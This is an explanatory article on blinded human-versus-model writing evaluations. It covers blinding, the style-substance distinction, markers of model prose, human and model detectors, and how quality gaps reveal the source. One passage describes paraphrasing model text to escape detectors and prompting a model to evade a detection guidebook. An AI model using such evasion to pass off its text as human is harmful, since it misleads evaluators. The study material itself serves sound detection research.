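# Blinded comparisons of human and model writing, and how quality and style reveal the source

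## What blinding is meant to do, and what removing the name leaves visible

In a blinded comparison, judges evaluate work without knowing who or what produced it. Researchers use such comparisons to see how text from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compares with human writing, or how one model's text compares with another's.

Blinded comparisons hide the author's identity because a judge who knows it may be swayed by it. A judge who believes that models invent facts may search a model's answer for errors and overlook the same errors in a colleague's. A judge who admires the newest model may do the reverse. Either way, the score reflects both the work and the judge's opinion of its author, and a later reader can't separate the two.

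### The idea in medical trials

Blinding comes from medical experiments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, credits its first use to Benjamin Franklin, who was investigating mesmerism, a popular healing technique of the eighteenth century. He showed it was a sham by blindfolding participants so that they could not know when he was applying it. A modern trial may hide who is receiving which treatment from patients, doctors, the staff who measure the results and the analysts who work on the data, since any of them can bias the results. Patients who know that they have the new drug may report more improvement, and staff who know may repeat a measurement that looks wrong to them. Blinding matters most where the outcome is partly subjective, as with pain, and least where it is objective, as with death. Judging prose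 is much closer to rating pain. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) adds that no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it has entered a trial, which is a reason to blind from the start.

A drug trial achieves blinding by giving the placebo, a pill without the active ingredient, the same colour, taste and size as the drug. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline for trial protocols, describes the aim as two treatments that nobody can tell apart from the outside, only one of which contains the component under test. Blinding is possible even when one treatment is a tablet and the other an injection. Every patient gets both, and only one of the two contains an active drug.

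Two essays cannot be made to look identical the way two pills can. A manufacturer can change a pill's colour freely because the colour has no part in curing anyone, but the words a judge must read to score an essay also carry its writer's habits. A closer medical parallel is a trial that *CONSORT 2025* gives as a case where blinding is impossible, a comparison of the pain of drawing blood from the ear and from the thumb. Patients have to feel the needle to report the pain, so they know where it went in. A judge of essays may learn less about the source, because a text may contain little that points to its author, but the judge still has to read all of it.

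Even when a placebo looks identical to the drug, patients can sometimes tell which one they took by how it affects them. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Wilsey, Deutsch and Marcotte, 2016) discusses trials of cannabis for pain, in which participants may recognize the drug by its effects on the mind. Those who already believe that cannabis helps may then be more inclined to report relief. To reduce this problem, some trials of other drugs use an active placebo, which imitates the drug's side effects without treating the illness.

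Monaghan and colleagues point out that "unblinding" has two senses in medicine: the formal disclosure of a patient's treatment, for instance in an emergency, and the patient's own suspicion, built up from small clues. Here, the term is used only in the second sense, to mean that a judge forms a belief about the source, right or wrong, without being told it. A cue is any feature of a text that a judge can use to form such a belief. Blinding is therefore a matter of degree, and judges who did not see the names may still have formed beliefs about the source.

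### Three comparisons with different aims

How much a cue matters depends on what the evaluation is for. Comparisons of people and models come in three main kinds, and the judge's guess about the source plays a different role in each.

A human baseline is people's performance on a task, used as the standard for judging a model. To compare a model's tenancy agreements with a competent solicitor's, a law firm could give both the same instructions, take the names off the drafts and ask another solicitor which is better. In *GDPval*, a large OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), experts from 44 occupations ranked unlabelled work by professionals and by models, although the researchers acknowledge that style may still have identified the models. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that claims about an algorithm's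 success are more accurate when people do the same task for comparison.

In a Turing-style test, a judge has to say which participant is the machine, so the test measures whether a machine's replies can pass for a person's. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the original version as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator sits in a separate room and puts questions to two hidden players. Turing first describes the game with a man and a woman, where the man tries to mislead the interrogator about which is which, and then has a machine take the man's part. He wanted the answers typewritten so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator, and he did not want to penalise a machine for its appearance. Like blinding, this setup removes cues, but it removes only voice and body, which Turing considered irrelevant, and keeps everything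 a player can put into words.

A preference evaluation asks judges to choose the better of two outputs. The most familiar is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a request, say for a short speech for a sister's wedding, and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the four possible votes in 2023 and 2024: the first answer is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad. The names appear only after the vote, so a visitor cannot mark a model up or down for its reputation, and Arena counts only votes cast while the models were anonymous. The votes feed a public ranking of models by how well people like their answers to whatever they happened to ask.

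A Turing-style test measures the judge's guess about the source, so the judge should look for cues. In a human baseline or a preference evaluation, the evaluator wants to know how good the tenancy agreement or the wedding speech is, and the same guess biases the result because the judge's rating then partly reflects their opinion of machines, or of one company's machines.

Evaluators know that removing the name is not enough to hide the source. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) put the transcripts for its human raters into one format, including line breaks and punctuation, but the length of each conversation was still visible. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used a custom display to show both answers in the same visual style. It still treated the version with citations as secondary, because the works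 a system cites, and how it cites them, can differ between vendors. When the judge is a language model, designers can at least tell it to ignore such clues. The judge's instructions in *WorkFactory* (2026) forbid it to infer a system's identity from style, filenames or self-description, which can all hold clues to that identity.

### Style and substance in two short answers

What remains after the name has gone is of two sorts. Surface style covers the features that could change while the content stayed the same, such as length, formatting, word choice and tone. Substance is what the text says or does: its facts, ideas and reasoning or, in the case of a program, code that works. An invented example shows how far the distinction holds. Someone asks why their bicycle chain slips when they pedal hard, and gets two answers. One is clipped and a little untidy:

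> Chain's worn, probably. Measure 12 full links pin to pin, shd be 12 inches. Over 12 1/16 = new chain. If that one skips too its the rear cogs, mine were shot

The other is long, balanced and hedged:

> A chain that slips under load can have several possible causes, and it is worth considering each of them carefully. In many cases the chain itself has worn over time, although worn sprockets or a poorly adjusted derailleur can produce very similar symptoms. You may wish to check the chain for signs of wear and replace it if necessary. If the problem continues, a qualified mechanic should be able to identify the cause and recommend the best solution for your bicycle.

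Sprockets are the cogs, and the derailleur shifts the chain between them. A rough way to sort the differences is to ask what a careful editor could alter without changing what the cyclist learns.

| What differs | Clipped answer | Hedged answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | "shd", "its", no final full stop | Correct throughout | Style |
| Stock phrases | None | "it is worth considering each of them carefully" | Style |
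| How to check for wear | A measurement and a limit | "signs of wear", unexplained | Substance |
| Causes named | Chain, rear cogs | Chain, sprockets, derailleur | Substance |
| Confidence | One probable cause | Several possible causes | Arguably both |
| Length | About 30 words | About 80 words | Arguably both |
| Personal experience | "mine were shot" | None | Arguably both |

The editor could correct the spelling without losing anything, but without the figure of 12 1/16 inches, the cyclist wouldn't know when to buy a new chain. The hedged answer also has substance, since it mentions the derailleur, which the clipped one leaves out.

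Confidence is harder to classify as style or content. "Can have several possible causes" may be only a habit of speech, which would make it style. But it may also be a sincere report that the evidence fits causes other than the chain, in which case an editor who cuts it changes the claim. Length is also partly style and partly content, since some of the extra fifty words are padding and some discuss the derailleur. The remark about the writer's own cogs is chatty, but it also offers a small piece of evidence.

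Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, formally separate substance from presentation in proposals of scientific ideas. They write an idea as a pair, I = ⟨S, T⟩. S is the substance: the research problem, the proposed mechanism, the relations between variables and the verifiable contributions. T is the presentation, which includes verbosity, rhetorical strength, narrative structure, confidence and claims of novelty. If a judge responds only to substance, changing T while holding S fixed should not change the score. The scheme is clear and useful, but treating confidence as presentation suits research proposals better than it suits the bicycle example. A proposal can state the same mechanism boldly or meekly, whereas how sure an adviser is forms part of the advice. Ji and colleagues themselves observe that substance and style are entangled in raw text.

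Judges may also disagree about whether such a feature makes an answer better or worse. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeProfile* that whether an answer is detailed enough, or suitably cautious, may depend on the judge's standard, and that no single verdict is then correct. A beginner might welcome the advice to see a mechanic, while someone with a ruler already in hand would find it useless.

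### From a feature to a guess to a score

Neither bicycle answer has a name on it, but many readers will already have guessed whether a person or a model wrote each one. The dropped letters and the worn-out cogs suggest a person typing on a phone, while the even tone and careful list of possibilities suggest a model. These guesses could be wrong, because anyone can instruct a model to write in a clipped style, and people were writing hedged answers for company help pages long before chatbots existed.

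A judge's guess about the source can affect the score, and a wrong guess may bias it as much as a right one. This happens when the judge notices a feature of the text, takes it as a sign of the source, and scores the text differently because of that belief. A judge may not take all three steps, so evidence that judges can identify the source doesn't by itself show that their scores are biased.

Style can also affect the score without the judge guessing the source. A judge who likes tidy paragraphs may give the hedged answer a higher mark for them. Better blinding would not change that mark, because it doesn't depend on a belief about the source. If we add G for the judge's guess to the notation above, the score can depend on S, T and G. Evaluators usually want it to depend on S, may or may not want it to depend on T, and hide the source so that it won't depend on G. Removing the name takes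 away the most direct way to guess the source, but the judge can still guess from S or T.

When the guess comes from T, style has revealed the source. The cues include misspellings, stock phrases and frequent headings. An editor could in principle remove them by giving both answers the same spelling, tone and layout, much as an active placebo mimics a drug's side effects. But in the rows of the table that are arguably both, the editor cannot even out the style without changing the content.

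When the guess comes from S, quality has revealed the source, and no such repair exists. If an editor rewrites both bicycle answers in the same plain prose, only one will still contain a measurement. A judge who thinks models are vague will attribute the measurement to a person, while a judge who thinks models know more than most cyclists will attribute it to a model. The editor could prevent both inferences only by deleting the measurement, which is what the judge was supposed to assess. If one source does better work than the other, the difference in quality is a cue to the source.

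Medical trials face the same difficulty. Some ask patients at the end which treatment they think they had, to check the blinding, though *CONSORT 2025* does not include this check among its items. By then patients often know whether they have recovered, and those who have may correctly guess that they took the drug. A high rate of correct guesses may therefore mean that the blinding failed or only that the drug worked. Similarly, a judge who correctly identifies the model's answer may have recognised a turn of phrase, or may have recognised the better answer and known which source tends to write better ones. In the second case, the answer deserves a higher score on its merits, but the judge's feelings about models may also raise or lower the score, and a single number does not separate the two effects.

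## The features that mark model writing, and who can recognise them

Researchers can study how model writing differs from human writing by giving a model a task that a person has already done and counting features in both texts. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do LLMs write like humans?* with 12,000 English texts by people, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text and had six models continue the first chunk in the same style for another 500 words. The researchers then compared each continuation with the person's own second chunk, so that topic and genre stayed roughly the same. For every chunk, software counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

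Given only those counts, a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into groups, mistook 4.2% of the model texts for human ones and 9.8% of the human texts for model ones. Similar classifiers did much worse on scientific abstracts from an older model, so the differences they had learned did not carry over to every genre and model.

In the bicycle example, a feature was style if an editor could remove it without changing what the cyclist learned. Style can still affect quality, since it may make the same information easier or harder to read.

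### Favoured words and templates

Certain words appear far more often in model text than in human text. In Reinhart and colleagues' texts, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, "tapestry" 155 times and "intricate" 119 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. GPT-4o used these words across many genres, including some where readers would not expect them.

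The distinctive word choice and grammar of model writing seem to come from instruction tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns to answer questions and carry out tasks. A base model has only learned to continue text. Meta released its Llama 3 models in both forms. The base versions used words and grammatical constructions at rates close to people's, but the tuned versions did not. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones.

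The words that models favour are a matter of style, because an editor can replace "tapestry" with "mixture" without losing anything. In a news report, they also make the writing slightly worse.

Models also repeat whole phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines a book that ChatGPT wrote, in which "despite these challenges" occurs 16 times and "I began to" more than 50 times. Neither phrase is odd by itself, so a reader needs a long text, or several texts by the same model, to notice the pattern. Repetition is a feature of style, but it also lowers quality by making a book duller.

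Models can also follow a template across a whole document. *StoryScope* (2026) compares stories, most of them several thousand words long, that people and five models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. It describes each story by 304 narrative features. The five models' stories cluster together, apart from the human ones. Even after the researchers had edited the stories for style, a classifier separated the two groups with a score of 93.9%. This cue reflects quality as much as the models' habits, because plot is part of a story's substance and a predictable plot is usually a weakness.

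### Grammar and density

Grammar is harder to notice than vocabulary, but the differences are large. These are the rates that Reinhart and colleagues measured for GPT-4o:

| Construction | Example | Rate compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That she won surprised everyone" | 2.6 times |
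| Nominalisation, a noun made from a verb or adjective | "deforestation", "consumption" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "the old road and the new bridge" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken" | About half |

Most of these constructions use nouns to pack more information into each sentence. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) finds more participles, more nominalisations and longer words in model text than in either student reports or expert writing, which suggests that the models are not simply writing like experts. Some findings of this kind differ between studies. *"It is important to consult" a linguist* cites earlier work in which AI text contained more passives than human text, the opposite of the GPT-4o result.

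Model text is also less personal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that model-written essays have half as many pronouns as people's own, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits to an essay, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. This is partly style, but an essay that loses "I" often loses the writer's experience too, which may have been the evidence for the argument. Scientific text can also lose content. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds fewer dates in passages that a model has rewritten, because models often remove references. A program counts the missing dates as a difference in language, though the reader has lost information.

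These studies mostly measured models from 2024 and 2025. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) covered newer ones, using chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, as well as several smaller models. It counted constructions that psychologists have linked to slower or harder reading. All nine recent models used more rare word pairs than people did, and more often gave a lifeless subject to a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". Most also strung more nouns together, as in "reader-patience budget", and left longer gaps between words that depend on each other.

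The human comparison texts were only a rough match, since film subtitles stood in for chat, so the researchers added a second test. They translated each model sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but replaces much of the wording. If a construction became rarer after the round trip, the model had used it where another wording would have meant the same thing. Most of the constructions became rarer in chat and coding, and the changes were smaller in essays.

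This density counts as style by the editor's test, but it also lowers quality, because a human reader has to work harder for the same content. Clark and colleagues suspect that it comes from training that rewards correct answers and short text without rewarding clarity. When they trained a small model to turn data into sentences and penalised length, it dropped the optional word "that" almost every time, whereas people keep or drop it depending on context. The experiment shows that such training can produce the effect, but the researchers could not observe how the commercial models were trained. The habit can also weaken between versions, as Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

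### Punctuation, length and tone

The em dash has become the best-known sign of model writing. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) finds that the share of press releases from members of the US Congress with at least one unspaced em dash rose from about 13% to 24.8% in 2025, after four stable years. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) finds a 3.3-fold rise in em dash use in the discussion sections of papers on medRxiv, a site for medical research that has not yet been peer reviewed. Eight words that earlier research had linked to models also became more common in the same period.

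Counting only em dashes can mislead, because scanning and encoding also affect which dash character ends up in a file. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, avoids this problem by counting every kind of dash together. By this measure, dash use was still about 70% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

None of these studies identifies which texts had help from a model, and a change across thousands of documents is weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose that 13% of congressional releases would have contained an em dash anyway and that models account for the whole increase. Even then, slightly more than half of the releases with a dash would have had one without a model's help. Dashes are purely a matter of style, and an evaluator can remove them in seconds.

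Models also tend to write more. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, the model's messages averaged 237 words, compared with 200 for people's. The research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 wrote about one and a half times as much as it was asked to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), average answer length varied by model from 72 to 150 words, and models' answers tended to be longer than the expert reference answers, especially on easy questions. Length is a matter of substance as well as style, since the models that wrote longer answers in that study also scored higher on an automatic measure of correctness, perhaps because a longer answer has more chances to include the required points.

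The main difference in sentence length is that models vary it less than people do. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* finds that six models wrote more sentences of 10 to 30 words (counting punctuation marks as words) than journalists did, and fewer long ones. An editor could vary the lengths, so this is a difference in style, although monotony can also tire a reader.

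A judge who treats hedging as a sure sign of either a model or a person will make mistakes. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, a model answered questions in the role of guests on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. The real guests often used phrases such as "I think", and the model rarely did. But in Reinhart and colleagues' texts, GPT-4o used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while the Llama models used them less often. Hedging is also part of both the style and the substance of a text, as in the bicycle answers.

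Model text usually has an even, pleasant tone. *"It is important to consult" a linguist* reviews earlier studies that found more positive or neutral sentiment in model text, and the tuned models in Reinhart and colleagues' study used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. Tone is mostly a matter of style, but an even tone becomes a fault of substance when a review should have said that a product was bad.

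Models also make few spelling and grammar mistakes. Such mistakes are a matter of style, but many judges also treat them as a sign of poor quality. A lack of mistakes is least helpful for identifying model writing when the human writing is professional and has been proofread.

All these differences shrink when people use models to edit their own work. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that model editing makes writing styles more alike while leaving the overall meaning unchanged, according to a summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A human text in a blinded comparison may therefore contain features of model writing, and a judge who notices them may wrongly conclude that a model did the work.

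### Readers who can tell

The strongest evidence that some people can recognise model writing comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, a model wrote a counterpart from the same title, subtitle and target length, bringing the total to 300. Readers saw the articles in random order and did not know they were paired. They labelled each one human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

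Nine freelancers read the first 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models, or did not use them for writing. These non-experts correctly flagged 56.7% of the model articles as model-written, but they also flagged 51.7% of the human ones. Their overall accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The five experts often used models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. They flagged 92.7% of the model articles and only 4.0% of the human ones, so they were right about 94% of the time. The researchers had not trained them and did not tell them which answers were right. The experts were only slightly more confident than the non-experts, at 4.39 out of 5 compared with 4.03.

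The five experts went on to read four more sets of 60 articles, each with new human articles and a different kind of model text. The majority of the five was right about 299 of the 300 articles:

| Source of the model articles | Caught by the majority | Caught by individual experts | Highest individual rate of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% to 97% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% to 100% | 30% |
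| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% to 100% | 10% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 17% to 100% | 10% |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 100% | 0% to 100% | 23% |

In the paraphrased set, a model rewrote each article after producing it, a common way to escape automatic detectors. The experts were as accurate as before. The rewriting had not removed the favoured words, which the experts cited in 88% of their correct explanations for these articles, compared with about 70% for the original GPT-4o articles. For the last set, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. The experts' majority vote still identified all thirty of these articles as model-written.

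Experts and non-experts disagreed about which features were signs of a model. Non-experts suspected any unusual or "fancy" word, while experts knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than models, but people made more errors. Non-experts tended to attribute any neutral article to a model, which explains many of their false alarms.

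The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including lists of exactly three things and contrasts of the "not only but also" kind. Grammar and punctuation came up in 25%, originality in 24% and the sound of quotations in 22%. One expert had noticed that models reuse the same invented names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles contained the name Emily or Sarah. The experts also thought that models avoided dashes, whereas the common belief today is that models use them heavily, so a cue that works for one generation of models may fail for the next.

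A single cue can be unreliable. One expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro uses both, and the expert caught only 17% of its plain articles and none of those written to avoid detection. Another expert, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. The majority vote did well because the experts relied on different cues and so rarely made the same mistake.

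The study included only five experts, too few to show how common this skill is. Russell and colleagues found the first by chance among five readers with mixed backgrounds, then looked for four more people with similar experience, all of whom also did well. These results show that the skill exists and that experience is a useful guide to who has it, but some frequent users may lack it.

### Why many studies find people near chance

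Other researchers have concluded that people cannot tell model text from human text at all. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments of news fragments on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average scores for human and machine text were almost identical. Text by each of the six models, from the small Gemma 7B to GPT-4o, scored close to the midpoint.

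That result is weaker than it looks from the number of judgments, because about 98% of the fragments came from machines. If the judgments followed the same proportion, fewer than fifty were of human writing, too few to rule out a small difference. All six models were also at least two years old by 2026. The study is better evidence that participants did not recognise machine text when almost everything they saw was machine text.

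*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Seventeen concluded that people did no better than chance, and only six clearly concluded that they did better. Ramos drew 24 estimates from the studies of text, and only two were reliably above 50%.

This count also understates what some judges can do. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of judges, not the number of texts they read. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physiotherapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, even a perfect score has a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to about 34%, so this study could never have counted as better than chance. The method suits estimating how well people in general can identify AI writing, but an evaluator with two particular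 judges needs to know how accurate those two are.

Experience explains much of the disagreement. In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) name the researchers on both sides and point out that people can become accurate after training, which may be informal. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 254 Czech speakers which text in each of 17 pairs was written by a human. About half were told after every pair whether they had been right. This group averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for the rest, and improved over the course of the test.

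Without feedback, people were least accurate at the highest level of confidence, when they were right less than half the time. A few were consistently wrong, which suggests that they were unblinded too, because they had noticed a real difference but attributed it to the wrong source. The same may be true of the 20 language instructors in Ramos's review who identified machine translations only 28% of the time, since a score that far below 50% is hard to reach by guessing.

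Text length also matters. Milička and colleagues used passages of about 100 words with the formatting removed, whereas the articles in Russell and colleagues' study could run to almost 1,000. A 100-word passage may contain none of the words that models favour, and it is unlikely to show a repeated sentence pattern or a formulaic ending.

Genre changes which cues are available. In Ramos's review, Hungarian readers identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time, while university teachers and surgeons judging essays, manuscripts and personal statements mostly stayed near chance. People write such documents to a formula, which probably leaves less to distinguish them from a model's. Whether a text is true can also affect recognition. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) reports that participants recognised the source of 58.6% of fake AI news but only 44.6% of accurate AI news. They may have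 attributed stories to machines partly because the stories seemed false.

A cue that fails in one setting may work in another. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people wrongly took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. In the more recent essays, where models used half as many pronouns as people, the same assumption would often have been right.

Recognition also depends on whether judges are looking for a machine. In one small study in Ramos's review, participants who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who did not know. Judges in a comparison of people and models usually know that some of the texts come from models.

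Finally, an average over many judges can hide the few who are accurate. Suppose one judge in ten recognises the source 94% of the time and the other nine guess. The group would be right 54.4% of the time, which is close to what Milička and colleagues found without feedback and would be reported as near chance. Yet one in ten judges would know the source of almost everything they scored. The proportion of such judges could be much higher in an evaluation with professional editors or people who work with models every day.

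### Models as readers

Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge, and models have become much better at recognising model text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts by the same models. The models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52.0% accuracy, mostly because they called nearly everything human. The next generation more often made the opposite mistake and labelled human texts as model-written. The models from 2026 averaged 93.7%. Models were not consistently better at recognising their own text than other models' text.

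Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested newer models on 36,427 documents, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Each model read a single document, without web access or examples, and had to identify its source. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents, a false positive rate of 0.01%. Pangram 4.1, a commercial AI detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human documents. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

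Models have become much better at identifying the source of prose since 2024. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, reached 94%. Most of Fable's errors involved human texts that a model had edited, some very lightly. The strongest models can also often tell when a person has written up a model's ideas, which is a separate skill and matters when people try to hide a text's source by rewriting it.

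Claims about automatic detection have failed before. Creo and Ranganath give the example of Fast-DetectGPT. Its developers reported a score of 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but later researchers measured 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46. Desai and colleagues therefore also used texts that appeared after the models' training had ended, which the models could not have memorised. Accuracy on new stories was at most 3.4% lower. The models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the new news articles that Pangram considered human. Nobody had independent proof of who wrote these articles, so some of the flagged ones may be errors and others may be AI articles that Pangram missed.

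Model writing is harder to detect when it imitates a particular writer. Epoch AI showed three models five passages by a writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. Three commercial detectors, including an earlier version of Pangram, missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. They missed 1% or less of the pieces the models wrote from a simple request with no author to imitate.

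In a preference evaluation such as Arena, the useful thing to recognise is which company's model wrote an answer. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the company behind each text. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were right for about 98%, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right for 59%.

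The models also explained their answers, and the researchers collected the traits that they cited for one company much more often than for the others:

| Company and models | Traits cited | Punctuation cited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT | Aphorisms, hedged claims, gaps in the evidence pointed out and left unfilled | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last "and" in a list |
| Anthropic, Claude | Fair treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
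| Google, Gemini | Stacked adjectives, clichés, invented sources and quotations in news | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

A model's explanation after the fact may not describe what led to its answer. Even so, the three most accurate models described the companies in largely the same way. An evaluator could standardise the punctuation without changing the content, but a judge should mark down invented quotations, because they are a serious fault in a news article.

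The models did much worse outside the three largest companies. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 35% of the texts from the other eight, and Argon for 12%. They also rarely identified the exact version. Among 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 named the right version once. Some mistakes were consistent. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output. If a judge made the same mistake in a blinded comparison, any bias it had for or against Claude could affect Kimi's score.

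## Why a real difference in quality gives away the source

Even if an evaluator removed every stylistic cue, a judge could still use a difference in quality to guess the source. The larger the difference, the more accurate the guesses can be, and that accuracy can be calculated from the size of the difference.

### A vote is already a guess

The law firm in the earlier example asked a solicitor to compare a model's tenancy agreements with a colleague's. Suppose she reads 100 unlabelled pairs and prefers the model's draft in 76. The model's win rate, the share of pairs in which she chooses its draft, is 76%. The firm then asks her which draft in each pair came from the model. If she believes the model drafts better than her colleague, she can answer by naming the draft she preferred, and she will be right in the same 76 pairs.

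A judge who knows that the model usually writes better can guess the source without recognising stock phrases. If she always guesses that the model wrote the better text in a pair, she will be right exactly as often as the model wins. With a win rate of 76%, she could therefore reach 76% accuracy from quality alone. She may do better still if she also recognises the model's style.

The win rate depends on how far apart the two sources are. Suppose that the quality of each source's drafts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread for both. Call the gap between the two averages d, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The win rate then follows in four steps:

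1. Set the standard deviation to 1, the average human draft to 0 and the average model draft to d.
2. Pick one draft from each source at random and subtract the human draft's quality from the model's. On average, the result is d.
3. The variances of the two drafts add up, 1 + 1 = 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2.
4. The model's draft is better whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d/√2). Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

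For a gap of one standard deviation, d/√2 is about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76. A gap of that size would produce the solicitor's 76 votes out of 100.

A judge who sees only one draft has less information, because there is no second draft to compare it with. The best rule is to set a cut-off halfway between the two averages and attribute every draft above it to the model, which is right with probability Φ(d/2).

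| Gap in quality (d) | Accuracy with a pair | Accuracy with one text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% |

These figures are for a judge who sees quality perfectly. If her errors vary as much as the drafts do, the variance in step 3 doubles to 4, and her accuracy in pairs at a gap of one standard deviation falls from 76% to 69%. The same errors lower the win rate to 69%, so a win rate from real votes already reflects the judges' mistakes.

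### Scores for single texts

Many evaluations collect scores instead of votes, and a more general result covers scores even when they do not follow a bell curve. Suppose a judge gives every text a score from 0 to 1, half the texts come from each source, and the model's average score is higher than the human average by Δ.

The judge can turn each score into a guess by using it as a probability. For a text with a score of 0.7, she says "model" with a probability of 70%, perhaps by drawing a random number. Over many texts she will be right about the model's texts as often as their average score, m, and right about the human texts as often as 1 minus their average score, h. Her overall accuracy is

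½m + ½(1 − h) = (1 + m − h)/2 = (1 + Δ)/2.

If the model averages 0.7 and people average 0.5, she will be right 60% of the time.

Drawing random numbers is a crude method, and a judge can usually do better. The most that anyone can get from the scores depends on the total variation distance between the two sources. To find it, take any set of scores, such as all those above 0.6, and compare how often the model's texts and people's texts fall within it. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest such difference for any possible set:

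TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where P and Q are the distributions of the model's scores and people's scores, and A is the set. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

The best guesser finds the set of scores where the model's share of texts exceeds people's by the most, and guesses "model" whenever a score falls in that set. Suppose 70% of the model's texts and 40% of people's score above 0.6, and no other set separates them better. TV is then 0.3. The guesser is right about 70% of the model's texts and 60% of people's, or 65% overall, which is (1 + TV)/2. This is the best possible method, so it does at least as well as drawing random numbers, and TV therefore can't be smaller than Δ.

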